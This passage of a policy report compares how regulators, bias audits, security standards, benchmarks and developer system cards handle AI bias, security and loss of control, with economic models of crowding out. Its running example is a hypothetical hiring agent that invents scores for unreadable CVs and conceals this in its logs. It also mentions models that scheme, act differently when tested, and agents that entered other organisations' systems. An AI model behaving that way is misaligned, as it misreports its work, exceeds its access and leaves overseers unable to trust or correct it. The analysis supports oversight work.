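When officials in Brussels, London and Washington separated the failures, bias lost its place or changed its meaning. Loss of control stayed on the EU's required list, researchers in Britain kept working on it, and it returned in the US as a research goal. This pattern fits the complaint of critics such as CDT much better than the view that the most easily measured risks always take priority, which would imply the reverse.

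Separation may not have caused the loss. The Trump administration objected to work on discrimination for political reasons and would probably have cut it under any heading. In the UK, ministers had already decided what they wanted the institute to do, and the new remit carried out that decision. The EU comes closest to a fair test, since its drafters called discrimination serious and had no evident wish to stop work on it. But companies were pressing them to shorten the list, and bias was easier to remove because they could point to other laws that covered it. They could not do the same for loss of control, because the AI Act had no other detailed model-level rules for it.

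## How duties turn into audits, standards and benchmarks

A company with a duty under a statute or a code of practice eventually has to produce a document that a regulator or customer can read, such as an audit report, a certificate or a table of test scores. There are now established formats for documents on bias and security, but fewer for misalignment, where developers write most of the reports themselves.

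### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

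The auditor computes an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. For a tool that selects candidates, the calculation is the same as under the four-fifths rule, so the hiring agent's ratio would again be 0.60. But the law sets no minimum, so the employer could publish that figure and keep using the agent. The city can impose penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day for a missing audit, but discrimination law determines whether a low ratio is unlawful.

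When a tool only gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. If the agent scores 100 men and 100 women, and 52 men and 48 women are above the median, the impact ratio is 0.48 / 0.52 = 0.92, which is close to parity. But an employer who interviews only the top 20 might find 15 men and 5 women among them, a ratio of 0.33. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) criticises the city's audits for relying on metrics that do not represent how employers use the tools.

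The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. The hiring agent is covered because it rejects people without a recruiter. If the employer had a recruiter look at each rejection and treated the agent's score as one of several equal factors, the agent could fall outside the law. The employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging that decision.

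### How few employers published one

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found 18 audit reports (about 5% of employers) and 13 notices to candidates (about 3%). Employers without a report did not necessarily break the law. They might not use such a tool, might have decided that their tool was out of scope, or might have put the report where the students could not find it. An outsider cannot distinguish these cases from a violation, and the title refers to this uncertainty.

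Some employers may also be better off without an audit. The penalty for one continuing violation is at most $1,500 × 365 = $547,500 a year. A published ratio of 0.60 could help rejected applicants bring a discrimination case that costs the employer much more.

Gerchick and colleagues searched until November 2024 and found 44 reports with 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software, according to an industry report. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap is at most suggestive of noncompliance.

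### What the published ratios leave out

The results look better when counted by ratio than by report. Of the students' 18 reports, 13 were distinct. These contained 386 impact ratios, 96% of which were above 0.8. In a larger sample, Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. These figures are compatible because a report contains about 30 ratios on average. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 71% of reports would contain at least one that did (1 − 0.96^30).

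Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If n people in a group applied, s of them got through, and x applicants are of unknown group, then the group's true selection rate lies somewhere in the range

s / (n + x) ≤ rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x).

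Suppose 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men advance, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. The published ratio is 0.80. If all 50 were women, the women's true rate could be anywhere from 0.27 (40 / 150) to 0.60 (90 / 150), and the ratio anywhere from 0.53 to 1.20. On this calculation, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that assuming every unknown applicant belongs to one group is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

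An employer's audit may also contain little or no data about that employer. The law lets auditors pool data from several companies that use the same tool, and use "test data" if there is too little real data. One auditor made up applicants' scores with a random number generator, which would not show whether the tool discriminates.

An auditor with complete data can still miss a disparity by looking only at the final result. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined Barcelona's public employment agency, where women made up 51.5% of registered job seekers and 49.8% of those hired. If everyone else was a man, women's chance of being hired was about 93% of men's, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the study found five disparities when it looked at stages and kinds of job separately. For example, the shortlisting ratios were 0.786 for jobs with mid-range salaries and 0.758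 for full-time jobs.

None of these audits tests for security failures or misalignment, and misalignment can make the bias figures look better. Suppose the hiring agent cannot open a fifth of the CVs from each group and invents scores that let 40% of those applicants through. The selection rates change from 0.30 to 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.32 and from 0.50 to 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.48. The invented scores therefore raise the ratio from 0.60 to 0.67. An auditor who took the scores from the agent's log could not tell that some were invented.

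### How the city checked the audits

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. It also reports that 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools never reached the right department.

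In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt add that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these bias audits and had produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues found, so it has an interest in stricter enforcement. The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, but would not commit to looking for violations that nobody had complained about.

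The department has since become more active under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client note, describes more money, more staff and a new division for research and data analysis. Much of the department's recent work concerns prices and subscriptions, but WilmerHale also advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

### What a security standard asks for

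Security standards specify the work a company should do, but they don't set a single figure for it to publish. In January 2026 the European standards body ETSI announced EN 304 223, a set of baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems. It developed from a voluntary code the UK Government had published a year earlier, and its 13 principles cover a system from its design to the disposal of old data and models.

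To follow it, the firm that makes the hiring agent would list the likely threats, including poisoned training data and malicious inputs such as hidden text. It would keep an inventory of its models, data and prompts, restrict access to them and check its suppliers. Before release, it would have testers, preferably from outside the firm, attack the agent. After release, it would issue security updates and monitor the agent.

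Each of these steps produces a record that an auditor can inspect. However, the standard does not set a maximum attack success rate, so one firm might release an agent when 3% of attacks against it succeed, and another might accept 10%. Omitting a limit is sensible for a standard that covers both chatbots and medical devices, but customers would still have to ask for the test results to know how secure an agent is.

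Two of the principles apply to more than attacks. One is that systems should be designed so that people can oversee them, and the other is that operators should analyse logs for unexpected behaviour. A firm that looked for such behaviour by comparing the agent's reports with its logs would have a good chance of catching the invented scores. But a firm could instead search the logs only for signs of tampering, which most security staff would think of first.

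### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A company that wants one certificate for everything can turn to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. The company must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, decide what to do about them, carry out internal audits and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, documentation and suppliers. The company can leave out controls it considers irrelevant if it justifies each omission in writing.

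An outside certification body then checks documents, interviews staff and samples records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. It shows that the company has a working procedure for noticing and handling problems. This has some value, because a firm without such a procedure would probably not notice a ratio of 0.60.

The certificate does not show that any particular AI system is fair, secure or aligned. The standard mentions fairness, safety and security as objectives a company might adopt, but sets no limits for them. In principle, the employer could be certified while using the biased hiring agent if it had assessed the effect on applicants, recorded who accepted the risk and kept the decision under review. The certificate may also cover only some of a company's products, so a customer has to check its scope.

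Workday announced in 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and the discrimination claims against it are still going ahead. The certificate covers Workday's procedures, whereas the court will consider what happened to applicants, many of whom applied years before Workday was certified. Anthropic, which develops some of the most capable models, has held a certificate under the same standard since January 2025. A recruiter could not tell from the two certificates which company had tested for discrimination and which for loss of control.

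### Europe's unfinished standards

The AI Act needs something more specific, because a company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption that it complies with the law. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to cover ten subjects:

- risk management
- governance and quality of datasets
- record-keeping
- transparency
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
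- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment

This list follows the Act's articles on high-risk systems. It covers bias mainly under datasets, and the committee has been drafting a separate document on how to measure and manage bias. Cybersecurity has its own entry, but misalignment does not, so anything on misalignment would have to come under risk management, robustness or human oversight. The request does not cover general-purpose models.

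CEN and CENELEC could not adopt ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged. The Commission's Joint Research Centre pointed out in 2024 that existing international standards mostly deal with risks to an organisation's own objectives, while the Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company can manage the risk to itself by buying insurance against discrimination claims, but the insurance doesn't protect applicants from discrimination.

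The committee missed its original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025, prEN 18286 on quality management became the first draft to reach public consultation. That month CEN and CENELEC also agreed to shorten their procedure, in some cases by dropping the final vote, aiming to make the main standards available by the end of 2026. Each standard will give a presumption of compliance only after the Commission has assessed it and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. The high-risk duties are now due in December 2027, so makers of hiring software may have about a year to adapt to the finished standards if the committee keeps to its timetable.

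### India's fairness score

Much earlier, in July 2023, India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, the technical arm of the Department of Telecommunications, issued a voluntary standard that covers only bias. It sets out how to assess and rate the fairness of AI systems. An assessor uses a questionnaire to estimate the risk of bias, chooses metrics and thresholds, and then tests the system against them. A company can show the resulting rating to customers or include it in a tender.

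The thresholds make this more demanding than New York's law, which only requires an employer to publish the ratio. But the assessor chooses the thresholds case by case, and the standard is voluntary. It also suits systems that classify people from tables of data, such as credit models, better than language models that read CVs. The centre later drafted a companion standard on robustness, but neither standard deals with loss of control.

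### What the public benchmarks measure

Developers of general-purpose models use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani et al., 2025) examined how well six benchmarks cover the EU code of practice. The study used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label 194,955 questions by which of the capabilities and tendencies in the code each one tests. The model's labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions.

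| What the question tests | Number of questions | Average share of each benchmark's relevant questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination (false information presented as fact) | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Misalignment with human intent | 813 | 0.16% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
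| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Autonomous AI research | 0 | 0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one question can have several labels. Bias comes second by number of questions but third by average share, because one benchmark, BBQ, supplies 96% of the bias questions. BBQ describes a situation involving people from different groups and asks, for example, which of them did something wrong. If the description does not say, the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model that picks the stereotyped person shows bias. This measures stereotyping fairly directly, but the task is quite different from scoring real applicants.

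The figures for misalignment are even weaker than they look, because most of the 813 questions come from philosophy exams and test whether a model knows ethical theories. A model could answer all of them correctly and still invent scores for unreadable CVs. None of the categories in the table covers vulnerability to attack, since "offensive cyber capabilities" concerns attacks people carry out with a model.

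Prandi and colleagues also estimate how well the benchmarks cover each of the code's four required risks. They get 88% for harmful manipulation and 0.4% for loss of control. The first figure is misleading because they count every question on hallucination or bias as relevant to manipulation, and count questions with both labels twice. A careful auditor should not treat a stereotype test as evidence about whether a model can manipulate voters.

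The choice of benchmarks also limits what the study can show. Prandi and colleagues selected the six from those that five large developers commonly reported, and added one, Humanity's Last Exam, that none of the developers had reported. They left out SecureBio, a test of dangerous biological knowledge that OpenAI and Anthropic both used, which partly explains why they found only 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Almost 100,000 of the 115,700 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, are practice questions, while developers report scores on a test set of about 14,000.

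Developers run their own tests for dangerous capabilities and hire outside evaluators, but the six benchmarks include neither these tests nor the RepliBench tasks on self-replication from the UK's AI Security Institute. The three zeros therefore support Prandi and colleagues' conclusion that a company could not demonstrate compliance with the code using popular public benchmarks alone, but they do not show that nobody tests for these things.

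### An index that starts from the code

A newer project shows that public tests can cover more than this. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) present the Systemic Risk Index, which sorts 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under the code's four required risks, including loss of control. They ran the items on 18 models. Each item appears in several reworded versions and in a simulated job with documents, a conversation history and some pressure to finish the task. The original wording does not count towards the score, because a model may have seen it in training.

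On loss of control, Anthropic's models scored 75.4 out of 100, Z.ai's 65.0, OpenAI's 64.4 and Mistral's 25.2. Counting only the worst result on each item lowers the models' scores by 14 to 37 points. The worst case is arguably the better measure for a risk such as loss of control, where one failure may matter more than many successes.

Users of the index can also choose how much a model's abilities should count against it. If s is the safety score, c the model's capability from 0 to 100, and w the weight given to capability, the combined score is

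s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w.

For example, a strong model with s = 75 and c = 60 would outscore a weak one with s = 60 and c = 20 by 75 to 60 if w = 0, because only behaviour counts. With w = 0.5, the strong model would score √(75 × 40) ≈ 55 and the weak one √(60 × 80) ≈ 69. Either setting is reasonable, since w = 0 measures how well a model behaves and w = 0.5 also accounts for how much damage it could do if it behaved badly.

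Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge limits to what the index can prove. A human reviewer judged that 83% of a sample of altered items still tested the same harm as the original, so the rest may have tested something else. Of 21 users surveyed, 20 said they understood what the scores meant, but only 10 said they understood what the scores did not represent. The index summarises the available evidence and does not certify that a model complies with the law.

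The index also has no category for discrimination, because the code's required list has none. A developer who used the index as a checklist would test for loss of control but could forget about bias. One who relied on the six benchmarks in *Bench-2-CoP* would test for bias but could forget about loss of control.

### What frontier developers test

The leading developers publish most of their test results in "system cards", long documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, covers cybersecurity skills, a broad alignment assessment and the model's own welfare. It also reports tests under two company policies. The Responsible Scaling Policy deals with catastrophic risks. Anthropic wrote the other, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53, so the tests under it can be traced back to a duty in the statute.

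The cards keep security and misalignment apart. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports under "agentic safety" that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark run by an outside company, Gray Swan. It discusses the model's own behaviour separately, under "alignment assessment", and finds it roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. A reader who cared only about hidden text in CVs could use the prompt injection result without confusing it with the alignment finding.

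Bias and security scores are usually percentages, but conclusions about misalignment are often judgements. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. That was reasonable, but another company could look at the same incidents and keep its rating at "very low", and there is no agreed threshold for showing that it was wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that models often suspect they are being tested, which makes good results on misalignment less reliable.

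Other developers test much less. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a panel of seven experts. The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and several of the panel work on those risks, so one would expect them to grade loss of control strictly. Three of the index's six areas matter most here. "Risk assessment" covers how a company tests for dangerous capabilities, "current harms" covers how its products behave today, and "existential safety" covers its plans for controlling much more advanced AI.

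| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | F | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | F |
| xAI | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

No company did better on existential safety than on current harms. The grades measure adequacy, and producing an adequate plan for controlling superhuman AI is much harder than making a chatbot polite, so this pattern may not mean that companies concentrate on problems they can measure. "Current harms" is also far broader than bias, and reviewers used it to criticise military contracts, among other things.

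Companies seem to test roughly what their own governments ask about. Risk assessment is the fairer comparison with current harms because it concerns testing. The three leading companies did about as well on risk assessment as on current harms, Meta and xAI did better, and only the three Chinese companies did clearly worse. The Future of Life Institute attributes the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely to Chinese regulation, which has so far focused more on the content models produce for the public than on whether people could lose control of them.

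The Future of Life Institute praises Anthropic for testing whether its models scheme, meaning secretly work against their developers, and Alibaba Cloud for being more open about misalignment than its peers. It criticises xAI for publishing no data on whether its models can do AI research. Yet xAI came third, with a C+, in the Systemic Risk Index by Emmerson and colleagues. The results can differ because the index grades how models respond to test items, while the institute grades what companies do, and a company can release a fairly well-behaved model without having tested it much.

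### What ordinary firms work on

Most companies that use AI never train a frontier model, and their staff deal with different problems. In a 2025 survey of more than 670 people by the International Association of Privacy Professionals and Credo AI, a maker of governance software, 77% said their organisations were working on AI governance. About half of the people doing this work were on ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. People on these teams know how to read a discrimination statute or a data protection notice, but few would know how to test an agent by planting an unreadable file and checking the agent's log.

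Later that year, the consultancy EY surveyed 975 senior executives at large companies about losses from AI. The most common risks they reported were breaches of AI regulations (57%), harm to sustainability goals (55%) and biased output (53%). EY sells advice on these subjects, so it is not a neutral source, and executives may not know what their systems do. But they were clearly thinking about bias, even though no AI-specific duty on bias yet applied to most of them.

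McKinsey, another consultancy, surveyed 1,993 people in mid-2025 about harm from AI in their organisations. Among those whose organisations used AI, 51% reported at least one bad consequence, and the most common cause was inaccuracy. That category can obscure what went wrong. For example, an employer that discovered its hiring agent had invented scores would probably have reported it as inaccuracy.

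## Why effort moves towards what can be measured

A company can buy a bias audit or a security certificate far more easily than it can obtain evidence that people will keep control of an advanced model. Doing more audits may take effort away from loss-of-control work, but it might also leave that work unchanged, and some of the work might serve both purposes. A well-known economic model describes when each outcome occurs.

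### A model with two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines how an employer should pay someone with several tasks when some results are harder to measure than others. In one of its examples, teachers paid according to test scores may work harder on the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

The same reasoning applies to a company that divides its effort between bias or security checks (task 1) and loss-of-control work (task 2). Let e1 and e2 be the effort it puts into each, and suppose that a unit of effort produces a unit of result on average. Let b1 and b2 be the rewards per unit of result, which include fines avoided and contracts won. The cost of the effort is

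½e1² + ½e2² + d·e1·e2.

The squares mean that each extra unit of effort is harder to supply than the last. The number d, between −1 and 1, measures how much the tasks compete. It is positive if they need the same staff, zero if they are unrelated, and negative if work on one makes the other easier.

The company adds effort to each task until the next unit would cost as much as it earns, so b1 = e1 + d·e2 and b2 = e2 + d·e1. Solving for the second task gives

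e2 = (b2 − d·b1) / (1 − d²).

Suppose a new law raises b1 from 0.4 to 0.7 while b2 stays at 0.4. These figures are hypothetical.

| How the tasks interact | Loss-of-control effort when b1 = 0.4 | Loss-of-control effort when b1 = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They compete for staff (d = 0.5) | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| They are independent (d = 0) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| They help each other (d = −0.5) | 0.80 | 1.00 |

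When the tasks compete, effort on loss-of-control work falls by three quarters, even though its reward, b2, stays at 0.4. If b2 also rose to 0.55, that effort would stay at 0.27, and if both rewards rose to 0.7, it would increase to 0.47. Crowding out therefore happens only when the tasks share resources and one task's reward grows much faster than the other's.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also explains why a badly measured task tends to have a low reward. Pay based on a noisy measure depends partly on luck, and workers who dislike risk want compensation for that. If the tasks are independent and each unit of result is worth 1 to the employer, the best reward is 1 / (1 + r·σ²), where r is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. With r = 1, a variance of 0.43 gives a reward of 0.7, and a variance of 1.5 gives 0.4. Similarly, regulators who fined companies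 based on an unreliable misalignment test would punish some careful companies and let off some careless ones.

The equation has no term for the heading a law puts the tasks under, so grouping can matter only by changing the rewards or the competition between tasks. Suppose an auditor ticks a single box marked "safe" once the company has passed any test. Loss-of-control work then earns nothing extra, so b2 is zero. The company does none of it if d = 0.5, but still does 0.47 units if d = −0.5 and b1 = 0.7, because the bias checks make the work so much easier.

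### A bank, a frontier developer and a small regulator

A bank that buys the hiring agent has good reason to check it for bias, since rejected applicants may sue. The bank would never have researched how people might lose control of advanced models, so a duty to check for bias doesn't displace that research. But the bank ought to also plant unreadable CVs and compare the agent's reports with its logs. That job would probably fall to the few people who prepare the bias audit, and they would have little reason to do it if nobody asked for the result.

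Work on one of the bank's tasks can also help with another. An audit based on invented scores is worthless, so a bias rule that made auditors check the agent's log against the original CVs would also uncover the misalignment. Such a rule would make d negative in the model.

A duty on the bank may also affect how much the model's developer does. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) analyses a theoretical setting in which a developer chooses how safe and capable to make a general-purpose model, and a specialist firm then adapts it for a particular use. The two bargain in advance over how to share the revenue. In this setting, weak safety rules that apply only to the specialist can backfire, while suitable standards for both can improve safety and performance compared with no regulation.

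*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) makes different assumptions and finds instead that rules on the specialist firms do not reduce anyone's investment in safety, though very strict ones may lead firms to stop using the model. Each firm tops up the developer's safety work to the level the firm wants, so it invests less when the developer invests more. Both papers are theoretical. They differ on whether a rule for banks alone would do harm, but both conclude that moderate rules for developers are often useful.

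At a frontier developer, the people who test for hidden goals seldom also compare callback rates, so d should be small, although both teams need computing power and work to the same release date. Developers also have a separate incentive to do loss-of-control work, because the EU and California require some of it. Many of the staff would do this work even if it weren't required. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for this by assuming that people enjoy work up to a point and need incentives only beyond it.

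For such a developer, the greater danger is probably that loss-of-control work will shift from difficult research to tests that produce a score. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines this problem, known as Goodhart's law, as optimising for a metric that has become a compliance target instead of the outcome it was meant to measure. A developer whose risk tier depends on how often a model completes a forbidden task unnoticed could train its monitoring on that task. This would improve the score, but might not make the model easier to control in other situations.

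Crowding out is most plausible at a small regulator with one AI team. If the team has five people, time they spend on bias complaints is time they can't spend on anything else, so d is close to 1. With d = 0.9 and b2 = 0.4, effort on loss of control is 0.21 when b1 is 0.4 and falls to zero when b1 reaches about 0.44. The rewards for the two kinds of work are also likely to differ, because rejected applicants complain and a regulator gets credit for resolving complaints. An employer whose agent hides its errors doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

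Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting the tasks that are easiest to measure in one job and the hardest in another. The employer can then reward the first worker strongly without drawing effort away from the second worker's tasks. The EU's AI Office already has separate staff for compliance and for AI safety. A team of five may be too small to divide. Holmstrom and Milgrom also acknowledge that some tasks cannot be separated, because a worker can always work faster by taking less care.

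If the same worker handles two competing tasks and only one can be measured, the model implies that the employer should weaken the reward for the measured task, sometimes to nothing. A government that applied this literally would relax its bias rules until there were better tests for loss of control. People who face discrimination now would have good reason to object, and ring-fencing a few posts for work on loss of control would be a much better solution.

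Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest restricting what people may do when their performance is hard to measure. A regulator who cannot tell whether an AI agent is misaligned can still limit which files and accounts the agent may use, as Stix and colleagues recommend. An inspector can check those limits without knowing the agent's goals.

### Meeting only the visible requirement

Effort can move towards what is visible even when a law covers a single risk. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a vendor that sells an AI system to a customer. The vendor decides how easy the system is to audit and how much to reduce the harm it causes. The customer then decides how closely to monitor it. The vendor makes the system just auditable enough for customers to buy it, and reduces harm only as far as the expected penalties make worthwhile. Burnat and Davidson call this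 proxy compliance when the vendor does less than would be best for society.

The problem gets worse if the customer cannot easily change vendors. Finding a fault is then of little use to the customer, so the customer monitors less, fewer faults are found, and the vendor has less to fear. In the worked example, the system causes harm with probability 0.6 if the vendor does nothing, and society would be best off if the vendor eliminated the harm entirely.

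| Conditions | Probability of harm |
| --- | --- |
| Hard to switch vendors, no independent audits | 0.37 |
| Easier to switch, no independent audits | 0.27 |
| Easier to switch, strong independent audits | 0 |

Independent audits matter most here. Burnat and Davidson prove that strong enough audit rights are effective however hard it is to switch vendors. Their probabilities follow from numbers they chose for illustration, and they have not tested the model on data. The mechanism does not depend on grouping risks together, since a vendor could behave the same way under a law that dealt only with bias. So if companies produce plenty of documents but do little to reduce harm, that is not evidence that a broad heading is the cause.

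### How employers shaped the meaning of discrimination

The economic models assume that everyone knows what the law requires. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied what happens when the law is unclear. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not clearly define it. According to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, a podcast episode page on Edelman's research, this left employers to work out what discrimination meant and how to measure compliance. They set up equal opportunity offices, grievance procedures and written policies. Edelman argued that judges eventually adopted the employers' idea of compliance, a process she called legal endogeneity.

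In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested this on a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly inferred that an employer had not discriminated merely because such procedures existed.

Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, used the same sample to examine who won. In the trial courts, judges accepted at least one procedure uncritically in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeal courts, the share rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s. Each procedure accepted uncritically was associated with a fall of about two thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything. An employee with the sample's average chance of winning, 43%, would then have a chance of about 20%.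 The fall was almost as large as when a judge examined a procedure and found it adequate.

One of their examples is *Leopold v. Baccarat*, a harassment case from 2000. The employer's policy told staff to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, who in this case was the alleged harasser. The court acknowledged the problem but ruled for the employer, saying that "any reasonable policy will do".

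Krieger and colleagues could not show that deference caused employees to lose, because judges might have decided for the employer first and cited the procedure afterwards. The pattern did hold when they compared opinions by the same judge, so it does not arise only because some judges favour employers.

Edelman's theory suggests that companies will produce many frameworks, committees and training courses on loss of control, and that officials will accept them without asking whether they work. Edelman and colleagues found that judges deferred most when they had to rule on something they could not observe, and a model's hidden tendencies are at least as hard to observe as an employer's motives. The multitask model instead implies that companies will do little about loss of control, because results are hard to measure.

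California's SB 53 makes this possible because developers write their own safety frameworks. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) applies Edelman's argument to AI and warns of "publication without constraint". It also argues that formal rules have some value, because mandatory version histories and change logs leave a record that investigators can use later.

Under employment law, companies did better with measured outcomes than with visible procedures. Krieger and colleagues cite research showing that companies appointed more women and minority managers when they had goals and timetables and somebody held them to account. Diversity training and networking programmes were more common but did little.

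### Audits that check procedures

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, made a related argument in the 1990s about what he called the "audit society". Audits had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management. Auditors could seldom judge the quality of teaching or medical care directly, so they checked whether an organisation had a system for monitoring its own quality. Organisations responded by producing the records that auditors wanted to see.

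Power relied on examples and interpretation, whereas Krieger and colleagues counted court opinions. In *There is no such thing as audit society*, a critical reading of Power, Maltby notes that the phrase "audit society" was unusually successful in both the social sciences and serious journalism. Its popularity shows that many people recognised the description, but not how often audits check paperwork instead of results.

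Power's description fits some AI audits much better than others. It fits ISO/IEC 42001 certification almost exactly, because the certificate covers only management procedures. New York City's bias audits fit poorly because an impact ratio measures results, and it can reflect badly on an employer whose procedures are perfect.

Loss of control has no agreed equivalent of the impact ratio, so auditors have to rely more on checking procedures. For example, they can confirm that a developer ran every test it promised in its framework.

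### Other reasons for thin rules on loss of control

Few governments outside the EU have binding rules on loss of control. Grouping it with other risks could be one reason, if officials see a word such as "safety" in a list of principles and assume that somebody has dealt with the problem. If so, giving loss of control its own heading should lead to stricter rules. India did this in November 2025 but has so far kept its measures mostly voluntary. A year is a short time to pass legislation, but four other explanations deserve at least as much attention.

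Legislators may be waiting for better tests. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that regulators and auditors need standardised ways to measure compliance and risk, and that a formal theory of measurement would help to provide them. If the lack of tests is holding legislators back, rules should be weak however the risks are grouped, and should tighten soon after a trusted test appears. If the grouping of risks is holding them back, a new test should make little difference until someone groups the risks separately. California required developers to report incidents without waiting for a good test. The lack of good tests therefore better explains why no law sets a maximum rate of misaligned behaviour than why most places impose no duty at all.

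Only a few companies train the most capable models, so a short law can cover all of them. Measured by duties per company instead of pages of law, the EU's rules on loss of control are substantial, because those few developers have to follow a long and detailed code. But thousands of employers could use agents that hide their errors, and almost no rules outside finance deal with that. The number of companies cannot explain this gap, but how frameworks group risks might, since words such as "reliable" and "accurate" seem to cover the problem already.

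Companies may have lobbied legislators to leave out expensive duties. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), which is about controls on the military use of AI, describes a quieter form of influence. If an evaluation depends on models and data that a few firms control, those firms help determine what evidence exists and which risks seem important. Comparing successive drafts of a law with records of officials' meetings could reveal ordinary lobbying. Lobbying should remove or weaken the duties that cost companies most, whether those duties share a heading or have their own. If grouping risks together were the cause, loss of control would more likely be missing from the first draft, before any company had objected.

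New York cut the penalties in its frontier AI law before the law took effect, even though it dealt with catastrophic risks separately from bias. The cut looks more like a result of bargaining than of confusion about how risks are grouped. But when companies wanted a shorter list of risks in the EU code, the drafters removed discrimination and kept loss of control, so industry pressure does not always weaken the rules on the same risk.

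Some officials think loss of control is unlikely or too remote to regulate. NIST gave a similar reason in 2024 for leaving speculative risks out of its generative AI profile. If this doubt explained the lack of regulation, officials would also spend little on the risk, seldom mention it, and change their minds after serious incidents. If grouping were the cause, they would worry about loss of control but believe that existing rules covered it.

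The British prime minister prefers to agree new international principles before a domestic bill, which explains the missing law more simply than either doubt or grouping does. His government funds alignment research, so doubt is not the main obstacle, and he would be unlikely to seek new principles if he thought existing rules were enough.

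## How incidents are sorted between security and loss of control

In 2026, AI agents from several leading developers entered or misused other organisations' computer systems, mostly during tests or training. The affected organisation sees a security breach, while the developer may see misalignment, because nobody told the agent to do it. The label can determine whether the developer has to report the event, how soon, and what investigators ask about it.

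### What the agents did

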